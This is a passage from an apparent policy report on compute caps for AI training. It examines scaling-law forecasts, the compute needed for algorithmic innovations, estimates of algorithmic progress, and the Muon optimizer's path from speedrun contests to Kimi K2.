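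Developers also use the curves to compare whole training recipes. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models to evaluate a new mix of architecture, optimisation and data. Meta concluded that the new recipe could match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. This is Meta's own claim, and the announcement doesn't give the fitted numbers. Meta was developing larger models at the time, so it had an immediate use for the result.

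### Carrying the settings up

A training run also needs settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes between changes. The best values depend on the model's size. Meta used a peak learning rate of 3 × 10^(−4) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 8 × 10^(−5) for the largest. Developers can change the model's internal scaling so that the best settings stay the same at every size, or they can fit a separate power law to the best settings. *Skaling* (2026), which tests a revised form of the loss formula, used a grid of training runs in which rules set the learning rate and batch size from the model's size and data.

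Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law appeared but forecast poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

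Searching for good settings this way takes little compute, because most of the search uses small models. Lourie and colleagues calculate that training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, each of those smaller runs takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, hundreds of millions of times below a limit of 10^24.

Their forecasts were good across about one order of magnitude but became unreliable further out, because the estimate of E varied widely from sample to sample. This affected their comparison of two places to put normalisation layers, the parts of a network that keep its internal numbers in a steady range. The design that did worse at small sizes was predicted to overtake the other eventually if each design had its own E, but not if they shared one.

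Poorly chosen experiments make this worse. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, examine the common practice of training every small model with the same number of tokens per parameter. Model size and data then rise together, and the fit can't separate their effects on the loss. A developer may not see how uncertain the resulting forecast is, because standard confidence intervals can be too narrow. In simulations, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found this for forecasts beyond the compute range of the fitted runs.

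### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning are newer and less proven. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They measured the share of problems a model solves, which can't rise above 100%, and fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

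R₀ is the share the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling that share approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

A short test can pick the wrong method when ceilings differ. Suppose two methods both start at 20% with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first leads by 35% to 30%. The curves cross at 5,000 GPU-hours, and by 10,000 the second leads by 51% to 47%. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals with real methods. They argue that fitting the curve to the early part of a run can show which method will do better later.

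Their main demonstration was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed the forecast closely. This extrapolates by a factor of 2 within a single run, whereas Meta forecast a separate model with 3,800 times the compute of its largest experiment. The researchers used Nvidia GB200 chips, each with a peak of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 10% utilisation, the entire run would be about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow it.

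Such runs may not let the facility plan reinforcement learning for a much larger model. Khatri and colleagues leave a law that covers different model sizes to future work. They also found that a larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so a curve fitted to one model can be badly wrong for another.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the forecasts on tasks outside the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted curves and then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts were good for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning. They also fitted a simpler curve that rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. Over the first 200 steps, it was often almost indistinguishable from the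 curve with a ceiling. After that, the performance of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the performance of one trained on mathematics and code levelled off.

### Predicting what a model can do

Predicting loss is easier than predicting abilities. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the standard laws for loss can't accurately model performance on individual tasks. They used small models to predict the loss on a task's answers, then predicted accuracy from that loss.

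Meta used a similar two-step method to forecast Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. To link loss to accuracy, Meta used its older Llama 2 models as well as the small runs. The largest Llama 2 model had taken about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed those models too.

One successful benchmark is weak evidence that the method works in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. As models improved, performance on other tasks declined, rose before falling, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. Changing the texts used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. The researchers acknowledge that all their data came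 from two earlier projects and that better techniques may solve some of these problems. They also found that one task seemed to have no trend only because one project's models covered too narrow a range.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer. If the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, whatever their size or architecture. A developer who wants a better large model can therefore look for the recipe that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. The same scaling curves would be much less useful to a treaty body trying to determine at what size models become dangerous.

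The answer fails when the data change, and developers change their data often. Their choice of data is also hard to check. *DataDecide* (2025) notes that a developer usually trains one large model on the chosen data and never sees how the rejected data would have performed. Some newer formulas include the data directly. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for the quality of text and how often it is repeated in training, and predicted the loss on new mixtures with an average error of 0.15% for models with up to 7 billion parameters. These were predictions of loss, so the uncertainty about abilities remains.

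### What a better plan is worth

At the earlier estimate of $2.2 million per 10^24 FLOP, training Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $84 million, and the assumed series of small experiments would cost about $300,000. Preventing a 1.6-fold error in the split between model size and data would save about $6 million. Preventing a fourfold error, as Chinchilla did for Gopher's successors, would save about $40 million. Avoiding the 1.6-fold error would save only about $160,000 on a single run at the 10^24 FLOP limit.

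A plan for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP has no use while the cap holds everywhere, and it may be out of date by the time anyone is free to use it. A scaling-law fit applies only to a particular combination of data, architecture and training method. After ten years under a cap, the fits from the early years would describe models that nobody wanted to build, and a developer with a large cluster could produce new fits in a day.

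These small experiments don't require the facility. A cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to stay outside the monitored centres in MIRI's draft, could finish the whole assumed series in a little over eight months. The facility would help more with test runs close to the limit. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take those 16 chips about five years, but the facility could do it in under three days. A developer could then check whether a curve fitted at 10^22 FLOP still holds at 10^24 before committing to a run of 10^26.

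## Thirty-six innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train with the methods they already have. Better methods come from other research, and Barnett (2025) of MIRI estimated how much compute that research takes in the paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, from new network designs to faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, and asked how many could have been developed under a cap on compute.

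### Building the catalogue

Barnett started from Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. They were the strongest open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. Both build on earlier models, so he also went through LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. An innovation qualified, regardless of its fame or citation count, if a developer had used it in one of these five models or had cited it as the inspiration for something used in them.

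For each innovation, he made two estimates from the original paper. The total FLOP is the compute needed to train every model in the paper, including trial versions with one component removed. The hardware capacity is the combined peak speed of the chips, in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. An H100 reaches about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

The Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, was developed with little compute. Its inventors trained all their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth the speed of one H100. Barnett added up the compute for those models and got 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

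| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Lets a model weigh each token against the others in a text | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides a model's weights, and the values used to update them, among chips instead of copying them all to each | Negligible | 50,000 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Combines three ways of spreading one model over many chips | Negligible | 479,232 |
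| FlashAttention (2022) | Does the Transformer's central calculation with less traffic to and from memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Sets the balance between model size and data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown |

### What a cap would have stopped

Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

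His FLOP caps are stricter than a run-size limit, because they cover everything a researcher computes over a period, while a run-size limit applies to each run separately. The largest total for any paper is 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, so a run-size limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped none of the published experiments he counted. Twenty-one of the 36 totals are below 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a five-hundredth of that limit. All 36 add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the final run for Llama 3.1 405B. The hypothetical facility with 10,000 H100s could repeat every experiment in the catalogue in less than five days.

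The hardware result is less certain. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, of which 13 or 14 would have fitted on eight H100s. The innovations without a figure include nine of the eleven that used the most FLOP, and their developers probably had large clusters.

A shared facility would make little difference for the half of the list that needs the least compute. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation can do 2 × 10^21 FLOP in about a week, and MIRI's draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s outside the monitored centres, so researchers could do that work at a university. The facility would matter more for the entries that need the most compute. The multi-token prediction experiments would take almost two years on 16 H100s, but the facility could finish them in 27 hours.

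Innovations that take a lot of compute are becoming more common. Leaving out those that took almost no FLOP, Barnett found that compute per innovation grew 2.53 times a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), while hardware capacity grew 2.14 times a year. Chip performance per dollar grows only about 1.3 times a year, so falling prices can't explain all of the growth. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels may start to slow progress.

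The median may reach 10^24 before 2028. Reaching it in 2028 implies a median of about 2.4 × 10^22 in 2024, but the eight papers from that year had a median of 1.2 × 10^23, five times as high. If the median grew at the same rate from there, it would reach 10^24 in the second half of 2026. Eight papers are a small sample, though, and DeepSeek wrote five of them. Each paper's figure also covers all its experiments, so a limit on individual runs would start to constrain this research later than an equal limit on the total.

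### Short tests on many chips

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop. Eight of the nine do a calculation more efficiently without changing its mathematical result, so their developers didn't have to train a whole model to test its quality. They only had to run a few training steps on enough chips to see whether the new method was faster.

Some of the innovations needed a lot of hardware. By Barnett's figures, ZeRO needed the equivalent of 50 H100s, fully sharded data parallelism about 80, sequence parallelism about 350 and PTD-P about 480. All four are ways of spreading training over many chips. But a ten-minute test on the PTD-P hardware at 40% utilisation takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than an eight-thousandth of a 10^24 limit and far below the 10^22 at which MIRI's draft would start monitoring.

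Testing these four innovations at the facility would come closest to purely supporting frontier training. Under MIRI's draft, researchers couldn't assemble that many chips outside a monitored centre, so the facility would make the tests possible. The tests already run on large clusters, so there is much less doubt than with small experiments about whether the results hold at larger scale. Frontier developers have an obvious use for the results because a very large model doesn't fit on a few chips. Meta used all four in its Llama models.

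The gain from these methods doesn't appear in a FLOP count either. If a better way of dividing the work raises utilisation from 30% to 40%, a training run finishes in three-quarters of the time but still uses the same 10^24 FLOP. To detect this kind of research, an operator would have to look at how many connected chips a job requests and what it does with them.

### What the catalogue leaves out

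Published papers describe experiments that worked, so Barnett's totals omit failures and early explorations, and he calls them a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. If researchers ran nine unpublished experiments of the same size for each published one, the catalogue would represent 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 43 days of the facility's time. That would matter to an operator who rations total compute, but it wouldn't bring any individual run closer to the limit.

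Large-scale validation could exceed a limit on training-run size, because someone has to confirm that a method still works in a big model. Barnett mostly counts the first paper on each innovation and misses later tests by others. The count can also leave out the decisive test within a paper. Training Chinchilla, the model that confirmed the revised scaling laws, took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than five times Barnett's entry for those laws, so the entry can't include that run. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would still have allowed it, though not by much, and some of today's validation runs are surely larger.

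The study also misses unpublished work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which disclose little about their methods. These laboratories work at the largest scales, so their innovations may need more compute than Meta's and DeepSeek's. Barnett also left out post-training. He suspects that experiments there have needed less compute, since post-training itself has used less, but he warns that this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

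Caps would probably have stopped even less than Barnett calculated, because the researchers in the catalogue had plenty of compute and no reason to save it. Under a cap, they could use smaller models, abandon weak ideas sooner, run the same chips for longer or choose problems that need less compute. Barnett found that groups with more hardware also used more FLOP for their papers, as one would expect if researchers tend to use whatever they have.

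He also counts every innovation equally, although some matter far more than others. The Transformer is probably the most important entry, and it is among those that needed the least compute, at a 25,000th of a 10^24 limit. But the next breakthrough may need more. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

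Barnett thinks governments could influence algorithmic progress, but they would have to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same result. The most cited figure, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which the error also shrinks with time:

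L = (A/N^α) × e^(−at) + (B/D^β) × e^(−bt)

The symbols are the same as in the earlier scaling law, and t is time in years. The constants a and b measure how fast better methods reduce each term when N and D stay the same. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every 8 months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

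MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the other end of the range. It used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, it selected the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time.

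The slopes of these lines ranged from a twofold reduction a year at one level to a 30,000-fold reduction at another. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* rounds the weighted average of 57 times a year to 60 in its title, but the median was 16. Leaving out the steepest level lowers the weighted average to about 25. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with much less compute. The paper acknowledges that nobody had made AI training ten times more efficient in that week. Its overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

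Several estimates lie in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a common scale of ability. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, its main method gave an estimate of 6× a year, and two alternatives gave 10× and 20×. In the same article, Anson Ho, who led both of these studies, gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

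### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies count different things as progress. The figure of 3 covers only pre-training and is based on how well models predict text. The higher figures are based on benchmark scores, which also improve when developers get better at post-training. Scores can also rise for less useful reasons, such as training aimed at the benchmark. Reasoning models score higher by writing much longer answers, which shifts some of the computation from training to inference.

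The studies also look at different groups of developers. MIRI's calculation measures catch-up, or how quickly anyone can match an existing result with less compute. Developers who are catching up know the result is possible and can borrow from the original developers' publications and model outputs. A method that helps a small model imitate a large one doesn't necessarily help anyone build a model better than the large one.

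Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, raise a more basic problem, which is that much of the estimated gain in efficiency is unexplained. The earlier work by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the period's innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other studies' estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to under 100-fold.

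The researchers found much of the missing gain by changing the size of the models. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM at a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much at a higher level. Extending the curves to typical 2023 compute budgets gave a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes, the move to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

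If that is right, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas comes from two old ones, which help more as developers train larger models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. A cap would end that growth, and models held at 10^24 FLOP already have whatever gains the Transformer offers at that size. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute, including legal ones, to slow algorithmic progress, perhaps substantially.

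This result and Barnett's could both be true despite their apparent conflict. Barnett asks whether researchers could have run their experiments under a cap, while Gundlach and colleagues ask how much the results help when models stop growing. Under a cap, nearly all the papers might still appear, but with smaller benefits.

But the evidence for such a slowdown is weak. Epoch AI points out that the experiments with LSTMs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusions about 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP depend on a very long extrapolation. Better training data may also have contributed more than better algorithms, and data can improve without larger runs. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

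*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides evidence closer to the situation under a cap. It analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separates the effect of compute from that of progress shared across the industry. Shared progress was worth 7.5 times as much compute over the period, or about 3.5 times a year. At the frontier, compute explained 80–90% of performance. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Models trained under a cap resemble these lower-scoring models.

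For those models, progress of 3x per year seems a sensible working figure. It could be much faster in the first years, while developers can still learn from larger models they trained before the cap.

### How a fixed limit loses force

If methods improve by a factor of r each year, then after t years a training run at the 10^24 FLOP limit performs like a run of 10^24 × r^t FLOP with the original methods. If r is 3, a run at the limit after three years matches a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the original methods. To keep the ability of permitted models constant, governments would have to divide the limit by r each year.

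| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | After three years, a 10^24 run equals | Time until it equals 3.8 × 10^25 | Limit that offsets three years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 9.3 × 10^24 | 4.9 years | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^27 | 1.6 years | 10^21 |
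| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 2.2 × 10^29 | 11 months | 4.6 × 10^18 |

The compute in the fourth column is that of Llama 3.1 405B. The last row is there mainly to show that nobody should project a catch-up rate of 60 over three years, because that would mean training a model far beyond today's with less compute than the original Transformer experiments used.

Fast catch-up does happen over shorter periods. MIRI's post compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. Training the older one, Qwen2.5-72B, took several times 10^24 FLOP, so a 10^24 limit would have prohibited it. Training the newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth as much, so the limit would have allowed it. The newer model outperformed the older one when it reasoned before answering, but it wrote so much more text per answer that it cost more to run.

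In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would have to lower the limit once developers could train dangerous models beneath it. He adds that progress shrinks the cluster a developer needs, eventually to a size that nobody monitors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needs about 1,000 two years later. If the number needed kept falling by a factor of 3 each year, 16 H100s would be enough just under six years after 2022.

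Lowering the limit to offset algorithmic progress would do little to stop the research behind that progress. Of Barnett's 36 compute totals, 25 are below 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, the limit that would offset three years of progress at 3 times a year. At 10 times a year, the limit would have to fall to 10^21 FLOP. That would prohibit the hospitals' hypothetical scan-reading model, which needed 10^22 FLOP, but half of the innovations in the catalogue would still be below the limit.

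## The Muon optimizer, from short speed contests to trillion-parameter training

Barnett counted the compute that researchers used to develop each innovation, but a method that takes little compute to develop may also do little for a large model. Muon, a training algorithm from 2024, is a good test case because its use is publicly documented at almost every model size. It comes from a contest to train a tiny language model in minutes. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

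### How an optimizer changes the weights

At each training step, the backward pass calculates a gradient for every weight, a number that shows which way to move the weight to lower the loss and how sharply the loss would respond. The optimizer is the rule that turns these gradients into weight changes. A better optimizer lets a model reach the same loss on fewer tokens.

The standard choice for language models has long been AdamW, which updates each weight w like this:

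w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 and a weight whose gradient is always 10 both have an m/√v of 1, so they move at the same speed. If a weight's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight hardly moves. The last term, called weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and λ sets how much.

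AdamW treats every weight separately, although most weights belong to matrices. Muon updates a whole matrix at once, in three steps.

1. It keeps a running total M of past gradients, shrinks it by a factor μ and adds the new gradient matrix G, so M ← μM + G. This is momentum, and it smooths out noise from one step to the next.
2. It approximately orthogonalises M. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A few strong directions usually dominate an update. Orthogonalising keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones.
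3. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

Exact orthogonalisation is slow, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton–Schulz iteration. It needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Muon scales the matrix down so that no strength exceeds 1, then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each round turns a strength s into 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.68 and 0.71, so a ninefold difference almost vanishes. Muon does this only for the matrices inside the network. Developers usually use AdamW for the layers that read in tokens and predict the next one.

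### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s and compete to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text in the least time. The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes, according to a copy of the list of records on Ecosyste.ms. Keller Jordan and six collaborators developed Muon for the contest. It sped up the record by a factor of 1.35, according to its page on PyPI, a library of Python software.

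Contestants found many other improvements. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record was down to 3 minutes by January 2025. Wang (2026) wrote in a June 2026 social media post that it had fallen to 77 seconds after "AI-for-AI work".

An early version of the code, also copied at Ecosyste.ms, reached the target with about 5 billion tokens. Training the 124-million-parameter model on that many tokens takes 6 × 124 million × 5 billion, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, which is roughly 1/270,000 of a 10^24 FLOP limit. At $2 per chip-hour, even a 45-minute run on eight chips costs $12. Because it needs only eight chips, the contest could continue under MIRI's draft without using a shared facility.

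The contest's results are harder to inflate than those in many papers, because an entrant has to beat the previous record-holder's carefully tuned code. But everyone tunes for the same tiny model, and a trick that saves ten seconds there may be useless elsewhere.

### What Moonshot added for larger models

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how Moonshot added AdamW's weight decay to Muon and corrected the size of its updates before using it on larger models.

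The correction is needed because the typical entry in an orthogonalised update gets smaller as the matrix gets larger. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, the typical entry is 1/√max(n, m). This is about 0.036 if the longer side is 768, but 0.012 if it is 7,168, the width of Kimi K2. A learning rate that suits a small model would therefore change each weight in a large one too little. Moonshot multiplies the update by 0.2 × √max(n, m), which makes the typical entry 0.2 for a matrix of any shape, similar to AdamW's.

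With this correction, developers can reuse the learning rates and weight decay they have tuned for AdamW. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, now includes Muon and offers Moonshot's correction as an option, so any frontier developer can use the method for free.

Moonshot next compared Muon with AdamW in scaling-law experiments of roughly 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. The fitted curves in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* show Muon reaching the same loss with 52% of the compute. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a model that uses about 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. This took about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit and about 28,000 times as much as the early speedrun.

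Muon's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of training. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that Muon only matched AdamW when Liu and colleagues used it for supervised fine-tuning of another developer's public model.

### Kimi K2 and the exploding attention values

Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is three times the limit and about 800,000 times the compute used in the early speedrun.

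On the way there, Moonshot found that attention logits could grow too large under plain Muon. A Transformer's attention layers turn each token into a "query" and a "key". Multiplying one token's query by another's key gives an attention logit, which determines how much weight the model gives the second token when processing the first. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, describes a test of plain Muon on a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. The largest logits soon passed 1,000, a level that often makes the loss jump and sometimes ruins a run.

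Moonshot saw this more often with Muon than with AdamW. It hypothesizes that an update with equal strength in every direction is more likely to reinforce directions already strong in the weights. Attention multiplies the query weights by the key weights, so growth in either one compounds.

One known remedy, capping the logits after the multiplication, lets the underlying products keep growing. Another, normalising the queries and keys, doesn't work with K2's attention design, which saves memory by never building the full set of keys when the model is in use.

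Moonshot instead added a step called QK-Clip. After each update, it checks the largest logit S in each attention head, one of the many parallel units in an attention layer. If S exceeds 100, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(100/S). If S is 400, for example, this halves both sets of weights and lowers the logit to 100. The actual procedure is slightly more complicated because all the heads share some of K2's key weights, and Moonshot does not rescale those.

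In a test on a model with 0.5 billion active parameters, even a much stricter threshold of 30 barely changed the loss. In K2, 12.7% of the heads needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and none did after that. Moonshot reported no sudden jumps in the loss during the entire run.

| Stage | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Compared with a 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early speedrun | 124 million | 5 billion | 4 × 10^18 | 270,000 times smaller |
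| Moonlight | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 10^23 | 10 times smaller |
| Test that exposed the logits | 9 billion | Unknown | At most 8 × 10^23 | Smaller |
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times larger |

The upper bound for the 9-billion-parameter test assumes that Moonshot used no more text than it later used for K2. Even at that bound, the test would have stayed under the limit. This test revealed the problem that smaller experiments had missed.

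A developer could go further and start training a model of K2's full size, because a limit on FLOP doesn't restrict the number of parameters. It could stop the run at 10^24 FLOP, after about 5.1 trillion tokens, a third of K2's total. K2's largest logits settled into a normal range after roughly 30% of its training, so a legal test run could have covered the whole unstable period.

Muon also needs extra computation at each step for orthogonalising, which can slow large training runs. *Dion* (2025) estimated that the overhead for a run like Llama 3.1 405B's would in theory be just 0.5%, but the real figure would have been higher because the software of the time made many chips repeat the same calculation. Nvidia engineers later trained Kimi K2 on 256 of the company's GB300 chips with improved software and found Muon only very slightly slower than AdamW.

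### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

Moonshot's claim that Muon halves training compute may overstate the savings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives at four model sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They suspected that many published gains came from comparing a well-tuned new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW. In one popular training recipe, they made AdamW twice as fast just by choosing a better learning rate.

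They therefore tuned every optimizer separately. For the smaller models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that helped, and repeated this until nothing improved. They then fitted a formula to the best settings and used it to choose settings for the largest model. To measure the speed-up, they worked out how many tokens AdamW would need to reach the other optimizer's final loss:

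speed-up = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens the other optimizer used

Muon and similar optimizers that work on whole matrices were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest model. The speedup fell to about 1.3 times on the middle sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. In the longest run at that size, Muon did no better than AdamW on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 to 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that a 7-billion-parameter model would end up slightly worse with Muon.

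The best choice of optimizer also depends on how much text a model is trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues trained models at up to eight times that ratio, and in a few cases sixteen times. Muon was best at the lower ratios, but SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, overtook it at the higher ones. Moonshot's scaling-law experiments used only the recommended ratio.

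This is the most careful comparison of the two optimizers, but its largest run used only about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/700 of the limit. The forecast for 7 billion parameters extrapolates to a model almost six times as large as the largest one in the fit. Testing that forecast at the recommended ratio would take 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP and cost about $13,000 per run. The hypothetical facility could finish each run in 25 minutes.

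*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports larger tests that count against the forecast. One model had 3 billion active parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the other had 8 billion and trained on 1 trillion. Training each model took around 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW, and its lead grew at larger batch sizes. However, one type of layer trained better with AdamW.

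Batch size may explain much of the disagreement. The tests in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* included final batches of 50 and 75 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues' best AdamW batch for their smallest model had about half a million. In another study, Muon lost to optimizers that it beat in Wen and colleagues' tests, and they attribute the conflict to that study's even smaller batches. Developers need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so a small experiment with small batches could underestimate Muon's benefit to them. The two models in the 2026 tests also activate only part of the network for each token, unlike those of Wen and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable.

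*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) argues that Muon's advantage should grow with scale. In its mathematical model, simpler relatives of AdamW learn common facts quickly and rare ones slowly, while Muon learns both at a similar rate, which gives it a steeper scaling law. Small experiments agreed with the theory, but nobody has confirmed it at close to K2's size.

A slightly steeper curve would be easy to miss in small runs. If Muon's exponent were 5% larger than AdamW's, its speed-up would rise by only 12% for every tenfold increase in compute. The speed-up would double over a millionfold increase, which is about the difference in compute between the speedrun and K2.

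### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues describe the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) of compute to match what the old one achieves with C. The gain is scale-independent if f(C) is the same for every amount of compute C, and scale-dependent if it changes. A small experiment is enough to measure the value of a scale-independent method for a run of any size.

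Gundlach and colleagues looked for scale-dependent gains in models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. Replacing the Transformer's original components with modern ones lowered the loss but barely changed the slope of the scaling curve. The same was true of replacing SGD, the simplest optimizer, with Adam, AdamW's predecessor. Moving from the LSTM to the Transformer did change the slope. These results suggest that most innovations are scale-independent, but the models were so small that a weak trend could easily have gone unnoticed. Poor tuning could also have distorted the results, and the researchers admit they could hardly get SGD to work with larger batches.

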